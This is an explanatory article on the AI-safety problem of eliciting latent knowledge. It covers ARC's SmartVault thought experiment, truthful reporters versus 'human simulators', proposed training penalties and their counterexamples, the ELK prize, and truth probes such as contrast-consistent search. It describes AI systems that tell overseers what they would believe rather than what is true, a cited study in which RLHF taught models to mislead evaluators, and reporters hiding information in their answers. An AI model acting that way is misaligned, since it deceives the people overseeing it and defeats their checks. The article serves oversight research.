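# Eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems, and the problem of using AI to oversee AI

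## What an AI system may know and not say

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety research of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it has worked out, even when people cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a system represents and uses internally but does not state in its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to keep very capable AI systems acting as people intend.

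An AI system may know more than its users because it receives data that they do not, or because they all have the same data but only the system can interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. The operator sees a meaningless cloud of points, while the drone's software finds the size and distance of objects. The operator would like to ask the system what it has found, but developers train such systems by rewarding answers that look right to them, which may produce a system that answers with whatever people would believe. People might then need other AI systems to help check its answers, so the problem leads into the wider plan of using AI to oversee AI.

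### Activations and probes

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, computes a loss for each output (a number that is higher the worse the output is), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training to give an already trained network a particular skill or manner.

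Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that the company's model Claude computes between taking in words and producing words. Because a model's weights don't change after training, whatever it has worked out about a particular input has to be somewhere in its activations, which it computes anew for each input.

Researchers look for latent knowledge with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is true. Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

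Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether language models hold facts that they fail to state. They gave three small open-weight models about 1,700 questions, such as who a person's spouse is or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them against the known correct answer. They scored the answers in two ways, once from the probabilities that the model gives to its own words, which an outside observer can see, and once with a probe on its activations. For each scoring method, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and counted how often the correct one scored higher, a measure closely related to AUROC.

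The probe ranked the answers better in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, and the researchers do not know why the models differ so much. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

The models in this experiment had seven to nine billion parameters and were answering trivia questions. They failed to produce the right answers, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they were withholding them. The researchers also had the correct answers, which they needed to train the probe. Still, *Inside-Out* makes it hard to treat a model's output as a full record of what the model represents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) draws the same lesson from other probing work and treats the gap between output and representation as an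 empirical matter, no longer only a theoretical one.

### The SmartVault

ARC's report poses the problem through a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves, using many sensors and actuators (locks, doors and other machinery that software can move). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

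The system's core is a predictor that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate samples of forecast footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose forecast footage is predicted to earn a good rating. The owner can judge the outcome without understanding the actions, because a diamond sitting on its pedestal is easy to recognise.

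The search selects action sequences by how good the resulting footage looks. Some sequences stop the thief, but others leave a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which somebody tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage then looks as good as it would with the real diamond in place, so the search does not rule out this plan and may well select it if stopping the thief is harder, even if no part of the system has deception as a goal.

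More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also don't want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own software. They would rather extract the information the predictor already has.

Predicting camera footage accurately can require information that the footage doesn't show. Suppose a plan ends with the diamond in a thief's bag and a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The footage will show a diamond. A predictor that accounted for the theft but not the photograph would forecast an empty pedestal, and training would penalise the error. To predict the footage correctly across many plans, some with a photograph and some without, the predictor has to compute something that varies with whether the lens is covered.

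The argument depends on those many plans, because a predictor that always forecast a diamond on a pedestal would also be right about this plan, without representing anything about photographs. The report addresses this in its longer list of criteria for knowledge. The computation should contain a feature that tracks the fact in question, and that tracking should lower the predictor's loss.

For everyday use the report has a shorter test. A model has given a bad answer "despite knowing better" if three conditions hold:

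- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question meant to clarify the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation is a central case. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a central case of robbery. One who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not.
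- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its answer denies that the event took place.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and that people have to judge each case. They think this matters little for now, because the proposals they have examined fail in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

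Friedl and colleagues offer a formal definition that distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. They describe a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it names the value to which the system's own model gives the highest probability, given what the system observes. A system can therefore be honest and mistaken, and ELK requires only honesty. The definition assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. ARC regards the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core of the difficulty, so the definition leaves out much of what makes the problem hard.

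### Two reporters with the same training record

The proposal is to fine-tune the predictor to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions. The reporter is a second "head" on the same network, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to model what is happening. Before the vault acts on a plan, the owner asks the reporter whether the diamond will still be in the room. If the answer is no, the owner rejects the plan, without needing to know how the tampering would have worked.

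Developers cannot train the reporter on the plans that matter most, because people would often give the wrong answers about them. The baseline strategy in ARC's report is to train it on cases that people can judge. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that anyone can follow events from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but clumsily. People label these cases, the reporter learns to match the labels, and the developers hope that it will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already has to build an understanding of the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

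A reporter that does this is a direct translator. The predictor might, for example, represent the world as a list of what occupies each point in space, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and converts them into one of these categories.

The other possibility is a human simulator, which ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and computes what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone. To make this precise, the report models the predictor and the person each as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator translates values in the predictor's net into values in the person's, while the human simulator feeds the footage into the person's net and repeats the person's inference.

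The table shows how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" in four cases.

| What happens | Label people would give | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, tampering visible: a mechanical arm blocks the lens for a minute, then moves away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, tampering visible: the thief tapes up a crooked photograph in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
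| Diamond safe, tampering invisible: a flawless recording replaces the live picture, but nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diamond stolen, tampering invisible: a flawless recording plays while the thief leaves | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) | No |

The two reporters give the same answers on everything in the training set, so they have the same loss, and gradient descent doesn't favor either. Which one emerges depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and Christiano and colleagues say only that the outcome is not obvious. The answers differ when a thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a perfect recording, which is the case the owner wanted a reporter for. (If the question were whether the camera shows what is really happening, they would also differ when the recording plays and the diamond is safe.) An owner who ends up with a human simulator still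 has the original problem, a search that can score well through any tampering good enough to fool people, and now also has a reporter that says the diamond is safe.

Friedl and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to predict whether computer code is correct. Suppose every verdict is right. The model may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and nobody can tell which until it judges code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

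They also prove a general version. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it, and the training method does not favour any one of several systems that perform equally well. Training may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The proof establishes that this risk exists but does not estimate its size. The theorem does not cover methods that favour the honest system on other grounds, for instance by examining its activations.

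### Why labelling mistakes favour the simulator

So far every label in the training set has been correct. Now suppose that the developers collect 10,000 cases, and that in ten of them the thief took the diamond but a flawless recording hid the theft. People label those ten "yes". The direct translator answers "no" and is penalized each time. The human simulator answers "yes", because that is what people believed, and scores 10,000 out of 10,000. Correct labels favored neither model, but these labels favor the human simulator, which is the wrong model. Astral Codex Ten explains that after a single wrong mark in the answer key, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the marks, whereas "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" still does.

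A simulator gains an advantage only if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern. No reporter can learn to predict when a tired labeller will press the wrong key at random, but people who fall for a good fake do so predictably. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that behaves optimally however its environment shifts, is a simulator of the evaluator. Real networks are not optimal in this sense, so the theorem is best read as describing what better training pushes them towards.

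Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as the lesser problem. They point out that even perfect labels would not rule out the simulator, and that a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would presumably still favour it with a few errors. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. With 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 would do, while getting a billion examples without a single mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion. They think even that may be achievable if developers take enough care, for instance by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and by finding the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and relabelling or discarding them. This seems optimistic for invisible tampering, because people who checked the footage again would see the same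 diamond.

There is some experimental evidence that flawed human judgement has this kind of effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a language model for answers people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training with an imperfect reward of this sort to training with an "oracle" reward that depended on whether the answer was correct. People judged the answers to a sample of 160 questions. Under the oracle reward, correctness went up, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the model to persuade its evaluators even when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if training selects for looking right, but it does not establish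 that the model represented the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one, which is what ELK is about.

### Testing the methods, and the need for AI help

The lack of trustworthy labels hinders testing as well as training. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that evaluating a detector of strategic deception requires examples that one can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and they argue that the field does not have them. A partial workaround is to build a model organism, a model into which researchers deliberately put a known flaw or secret to see whether a method finds it. This makes the label certain, but a newly planted secret may not resemble knowledge that a model picked up over a long training run.

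Model organisms don't help the vault's owner, who still has footage that nobody can label. AI might help people label it. For example, an assistant might read through a long list of actions and point out the step that replaces the live picture with a recording. Christiano and colleagues suggest a critic of roughly this kind, which learns to point out how a person's label might be wrong. The critic would be useful even when it only left people unsure, because they could then leave the case out of the training set, which is much better than labelling it wrongly. More ambitiously, assistants could speed up science and teach people what they need to know to understand the vault's plans.

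But developers have to train the assistants too, largely on human judgements. An assistant that has learned to say what people find convincing would point out the crooked photograph every time. It might raise no objection to a recording that no person would suspect, and the owner would conclude that all was well. ARC's report acknowledges that the assistants may themselves be misaligned, but assumes they are honest in order to focus on the difficulties that would remain. The owner of a real vault cannot assume this, and needs to know whether the assistant is reporting what it has worked out or only what the owner would believe before relying on its account of the footage.

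## Training a truthful reporter: strategies and counterexamples

The vault's owner needs a training method that produces the direct translator even though both reporters fit the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues look for one through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to describe a situation where it would fail.

In each round, the builder proposes a strategy, such as training the reporter only on cases that people can judge with confidence. The breaker answers with a test case that describes how the predictor and the people might each work internally. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training might produce instead, as the breaker did with the human simulator to defeat the baseline strategy. The builder can still object that the breaker's story contradicts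 itself, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the objection holds, the breaker needs another test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker only has to show that the test case is possible, even if unlikely, and that the reporter's answer in it is clearly wrong. Some counterexamples are too silly to count. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then answers "banana" to every question would fit older training data, but ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly complicated networks should deal with it.

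Christiano and colleagues set such a demanding standard because they fear a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon after AI passes that level, with few warnings and little time to find another. They want a method that works however large the models become and whatever they learn. They also think the standard speeds up research, because researchers can check many strategies on paper in the time one experiment takes, and can study failures that existing models are too weak to exhibit.

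### The test case

In ARC's main test case, the predictor and the people each have a Bayes net. An arrow from one variable, or node, to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net gives the probability of each value of a node for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. For example, a small net for the vault might have arrows from "the diamond is gone" and "something covers the lens" to "the camera shows a diamond". Working forwards from causes to effects is easy, but inference, which works backwards from an observation to its probable causes, can take a huge amount of computation because there may be an enormous number of combinations of causes to weigh.

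The predictor's net is very large. The predictor fixes the nodes for the opening footage and the actions, infers the probabilities of everything else, and outputs a prediction of the later footage. The human's net has different nodes.

Assuming that the predictor works like a Bayes net makes it easy to say exactly what each reporter computes. A predictor could work this way, but Christiano and colleagues think a real one would mix heuristics, correlations and several kinds of reasoning.

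### Getting better labels

The builder can try to get labels from someone who knows more than a person watching the footage does. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

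The breaker responds with a reporter that does better inference in the human net than any observer would. It checks for all hundred flaws and finds number 9. It will sometimes miss the operator's trick, but only when the predictor has missed it too, and in those cases the direct translator would also be wrong. So the new labels give the direct translator no advantage. The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's own search finds an attack that uses physics missing from the human net, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. Inference in the human net cannot uncover that attack, so the breaker's reporter reports that the diamond is safe.

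AI assistants could help enlarge the human net, but gradient descent may learn some things far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, since developers would be tempted to skip an expensive one.

Imitative generalization is meant to close this gap by using gradient descent to improve the human net. The procedure searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would give the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. A trained model estimates what people would predict if they adopted each change. Somebody then adopts the selected change, uses it to operate the vault and labels the results.

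This proposal is speculative, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to have practical problems, but their counterexample applies even if it works perfectly. The net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", or its nodes with those names may represent something else, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopted such a net could predict the footage very well without knowing whether the diamond was in the room.

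An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or model uses to describe the world, and here the model's ontology does not match the human one. Ontology identification is the problem of finding how a model's concepts correspond to human concepts. According to ARC's report, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, were interested in this problem long before ARC was. A predictor might keep track of atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social change from principles that don't involve what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people would not recognise the predictor's internal variables as concepts at all.

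Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving, from aliens, the program that simulates our universe and the software that turns its output into video. Discovering the program by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. Finding out which parts of it correspond to everyday objects might take only a few years, and the right answer might be obvious once somebody found it. They are not satisfied with this hope. They want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net, because such a description could define the loss for training a reporter.

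### Penalising the simulator

Since better labels fail to separate the two reporters, the builder can look at how a reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises

*L* = *Q* + *λR*

where *Q* is the loss on the training questions, *R* is a penalty (a regularizer, in the language of machine learning) and *λ* is a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, *Q* is the same for both and training favours the one with the lower *R*. The builder needs a penalty that always falls more heavily on the simulator.

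**Complexity.** The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. It seems natural to penalise the number of parameters that a reporter needs. Let *h* be the number needed to specify the human net and how to do inference in it, and let *o* be the number needed to extract the footage from the predictor. Then

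*R*(simulator) = *h* + *o*

For the translator, suppose that the human net has *m* concepts and that the predictor has *n* nodes. If *d*₁(*n*) is the number of parameters needed to define the first concept in the predictor's terms, *d*₂(*n*) the number for the second, and so on, then

*R*(translator) = *d*₁(*n*) + *d*₂(*n*) + … + *d*ₘ(*n*)

When the predictor is small, the translator may well be shorter than the simulator. But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's definitions can get longer as *n* grows, with no obvious limit. Once their total length exceeds *h* + *o*, the penalty selects the simulator. If the reporter is trained to answer only one question, the translator needs to store only one definition, but even that can grow longer than *h* + *o*.

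ARC's report gives an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules use the state of each cell and its neighbours to determine whether it will be alive or dead at the next step. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these totals in terms of objects that drift, flicker and collide. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave. Its complexity is not quite constant in this example, but it grows more slowly than the patterns do, so the simulator can become the simpler reporter when the objects are large.

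**Computation time.** Penalising computation time might favour the translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the footage. But a large predictor can still make the translator slow. If the predictor has ten trillion nodes, even a trivial operation on a good share of them takes a while.

The result depends on how hard the simulator's inference is. Some inferences are infeasible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator may also be unable to answer questions about an encrypted message. The penalty works only if the training set contains enough questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's state. Without them, the simulator's time stays roughly fixed while the translator's grows. Christiano and colleagues consider this strategy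 more promising than the earlier ones because they cannot rule out that someone will find enough such questions.

**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes its forecast footage last, after inferring what happens to the diamond. Only the simulator needs that footage, so the builder can penalize each reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips in front of the camera. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen rips.

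The breaker imagines a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not steal it. A reporter can finish sooner by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, training can favour it, and the reporter will then call the diamond safe before the predictor has computed the theft.

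**Working with many predictors.** The builder can penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. This targets the simulator, which works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce nonsense in a network that used those nodes for something else.

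To get around this, the breaker proposes a reporter that stores a description of the predictor it expects and spot-checks the one it has. If they match, it behaves as a human simulator; otherwise it gives nonsensical answers. It works with exactly one predictor, so it escapes the penalty. A complexity penalty would count the stored description against it, but that description may be short. In a simulation of physics, a vast number of atoms can obey the same few laws, which makes the predictor big enough for translation to be demanding but simple enough to memorise. A realistic predictor would also have to represent the atoms' starting state, including that of the atoms that make up people, which takes a much longer description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the strategy, but they do not consider the question settled.

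**Inconsistency across inputs.** A simulator's answers may each look reasonable but seem strange together. Suppose repeatedly accessing one location in memory has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, and the vault independently has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The predictor's net includes the effect of the memory accesses on the camera. People notice the accesses but think they are harmless, and put the chance of tampering at 1%.

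Across many such cases, the footage shows a safe diamond about half the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two are independent. The simulator interprets the same footage using the human net, in which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. It reports each in about 25% of cases and almost never reports both, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. A person who saw this might suspect that the reporter was using a different model from the one that produced the forecasts, and the builder can penalise this pattern.

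A bad reporter could learn to pass this check too, by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them until the suspicious correlations disappeared. Adjusting them in the right direction would require information about where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to get it would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human net might reveal the same mistakes, and running it would take negligible computation compared with running a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and they think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large advantage.

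### The ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play the builder, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that survived every known counterexample. Entrants had to assume that the awkward features of the earlier test cases could all occur together. The predictor could be vastly larger than the human net and still have a short description, the simulator's inference could be easy, and some tampering could be impossible to reveal through any later action. An entry could win without solving ELK if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

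The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

Only the translator can give different answers about two worlds that produce identical footage, so one family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a program generates random choices. The reporter works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, uses the seed to pick one, and answers as if it were the real one. Its answers vary a great deal, but the variation is unrelated to whether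 the diamond is there. If the simulator takes much less computation than the translator, so does this reporter. The proposals earned only honourable mentions.

Many prizewinners tried to rule out such empty variation by requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI, most often for guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could meet this requirement by hiding information in its choice of words. Limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency would make that harder, but the reporter could still hide information in its answers about details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions would not help enough, because any case of suspected tampering leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone tampered with the camera.

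A related proposal had the predictor delegate part of its work to a model of human reasoning. The hope was that the predictor would get the most useful work from this model by describing the vault accurately. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that the predictor could instead describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needed. The human model would work out the result to predict what happened next in the room, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

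Some entrants looked for signs of a human model inside the reporter, for example by testing whether another AI could use the reporter's activations to predict human behaviour. A human simulator would pass this test if its workings were scrambled enough. Others tried to limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read. The careful thief is a problem here too, because the reporter may need fewer activations to work out what people will believe than what is true. Compressing the state first has a similar weakness, because the most compact summary that still answers people's questions may be organised around their mistaken beliefs.

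One prizewinner proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then on later attempts in half a second and a quarter of a second, until the screen goes up between two frames and the footage shows nothing unusual. The translator's answers hardly change across these attempts, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its state but greatly changes what that state represents.

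Another family of strategies would train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. With a simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer, and a small update at each step might then be enough to preserve translation. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because dishonesty would take a bigger change. In the counterexample, the predictor acquires a second, quite different way of forecasting that at first only slightly influences its output. The translator needs a new set of definitions for it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier. The resulting reporter would probably translate some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people about the rest.

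### Truth under a contrived interpretation

Suppose developers could guarantee that the reporter always translates, meaning that it has a dictionary linking words to parts of the network and reports whatever is true according to that dictionary. This would not be enough, because training would still determine which dictionary the reporter uses.

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its terms refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal logic of objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. A reporter trained on people's labels has to interpret the network in a way that makes those labels true, and the intended interpretation may not fit best. If people have labelled some stolen diamonds as safe, linking "the diamond is in the room" to a feature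 that tracks what the camera shows fits the labels better than linking it to one that tracks the diamond. A reporter might even predict what people would say and then construct an interpretation of the network that makes them right. Its answers would be true under that interpretation but no more useful than the simulator's.

The theorem does not show that a convenient dictionary exists for every network, because a network is finite and a single dictionary has to work for many questions in many situations. A reporter that constructs a new dictionary for each answer must first predict what people would say, so it needs at least as much computation as a human simulator. A penalty on computation that excluded the simulator should therefore exclude this reporter too. It is harder to rule out one fixed dictionary that happens to fit everything people have checked.

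Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no general account of what the right dictionary is, or even of why one should exist. Their rough idea is that the predictor's net and the human net each correspond to reality in some way that makes their predictions good. The right dictionary would translate from the predictor's net to reality, and then from reality to the human net. They argue that research can proceed without a general definition as long as there are test cases where the right dictionary is obvious, as in the Game of Life, where an object is a certain pattern of cells.

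Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues expect them to deal with it by checking whether their interpretations of different parts of a network agree, and by judging which interpretation is least likely to have introduced a concept that wasn't in the network. ARC also hoped to compare the reasons why each reporter's answers are consistent. These are plans for research, and the objection stands for now, because anyone who could state the checks in full would already have a plausible solution to ELK.

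### Do the counterexamples apply to real networks?

A counterexample shows that a strategy could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its prize announcement that such situations may or may not come up in practice. Most of the arguments also assume that translating what the AI knows into human concepts is hard, which might not be true of a trained network. If one neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, a reporter trained with a simple penalty could find it, though somebody would still have to check that the neuron did not track what people think about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people do, but they also leave open whether some of what these models compute is alien to us and has no short explanation.

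They defend the Bayes-net test case by arguing that it would be odd for a reporter to work on real networks but fail on this one. Nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to answer falsely, and a real predictor would probably sometimes do something similar to Bayes-net inference. They also tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied. But they think the messiness of real networks could postpone the failure. As a caricature, a method that works on an idealised net of up to a billion parameters might work on a real network of up to a trillion, because most of the real network's parameters would be doing something else.

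This is a good argument against trusting any of these strategies to work at every scale. It is much weaker as a forecast about a particular model, because it gives no way to calculate the size at which simulating people becomes easier than translating. That size depends on how the network represents the relevant facts, which researchers have to find out by experiment. Even for the worst case, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50%, and several of the penalties seemed to handle the simplest version of the simulator.

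Christiano and colleagues also described what they would do if someone gave them a powerful model and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails on new cases is probably imitating people in some way, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for being different. They thought the approach might well work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run searches or learning procedures of their own. Some entrants in the prize contest instead proposed keeping the reporters that agree with one another, which the Alignment Research Center thought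 would tend to favor the simulators.

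## Finding a truth signal in the model's activations

If language models mostly use the same concepts as people, a probe with a few thousand parameters may be enough to read whether a model represents a sentence as true. A probe that small can't contain a model of human reasoning, so it could not become a human simulator on its own. But language models learn from text that people wrote and probably already represent what people believe, so the probe might read that instead.

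### Training a probe on labelled statements

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one true or false. They run each statement through the language model and record the activations for the statement's last word at one layer (one stage in the network's computation). They use the last word because most current language models pass information only forwards through a text, so only the last word's activations can depend on the whole sentence.

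If *φ*(*x*) is the list of activations for statement *x*, a linear probe computes

*p*(*x*) = *σ*(*θ* · *φ*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *θ* holds one weight for each activation, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts *θ* and *b* until *p*(*x*) is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for the others. The language model doesn't change. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as *θ*.

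Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested how well supervised probes carry over to new kinds of statement. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network somewhat more flexible than a linear probe, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. When they trained the probe on several other subjects and tested it on scientific facts, it got 81% to 83% right, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Even after they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, the probe got only 53% to 60% of the negated facts right.

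The probes had probably learned a property that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations in the training data would likely help, but they also raise a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. People can only label statements whose truth is settled. Among those statements, "true", "commonly believed" and "easy to verify online" apply to nearly the same sentences, so the probe may learn any of these properties. If a few labels repeat a popular mistake, they favour a probe that tracks popular belief, just as they favour the human simulator.

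### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that is meant to find a truth signal without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions and writes out both answers to each, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). One statement in each pair is true, and nobody has to say which. The researchers record the model's activations for both. These differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Then they train a linear probe to minimise

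*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

averaged over all the pairs.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term adds a penalty that grows with the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the first term is zero but the second is 0.5² = 0.25, so the loss is higher.

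To answer a question, the probe averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which gives 0.85 in the first example, so the answer is yes. However, outputs of 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" would give the opposite answer with the same loss of 0.05. The loss separates the statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each group treated as the true one and kept the better score, so even a worthless probe gets at least 50%. The outputs also don't measure how confident the language model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

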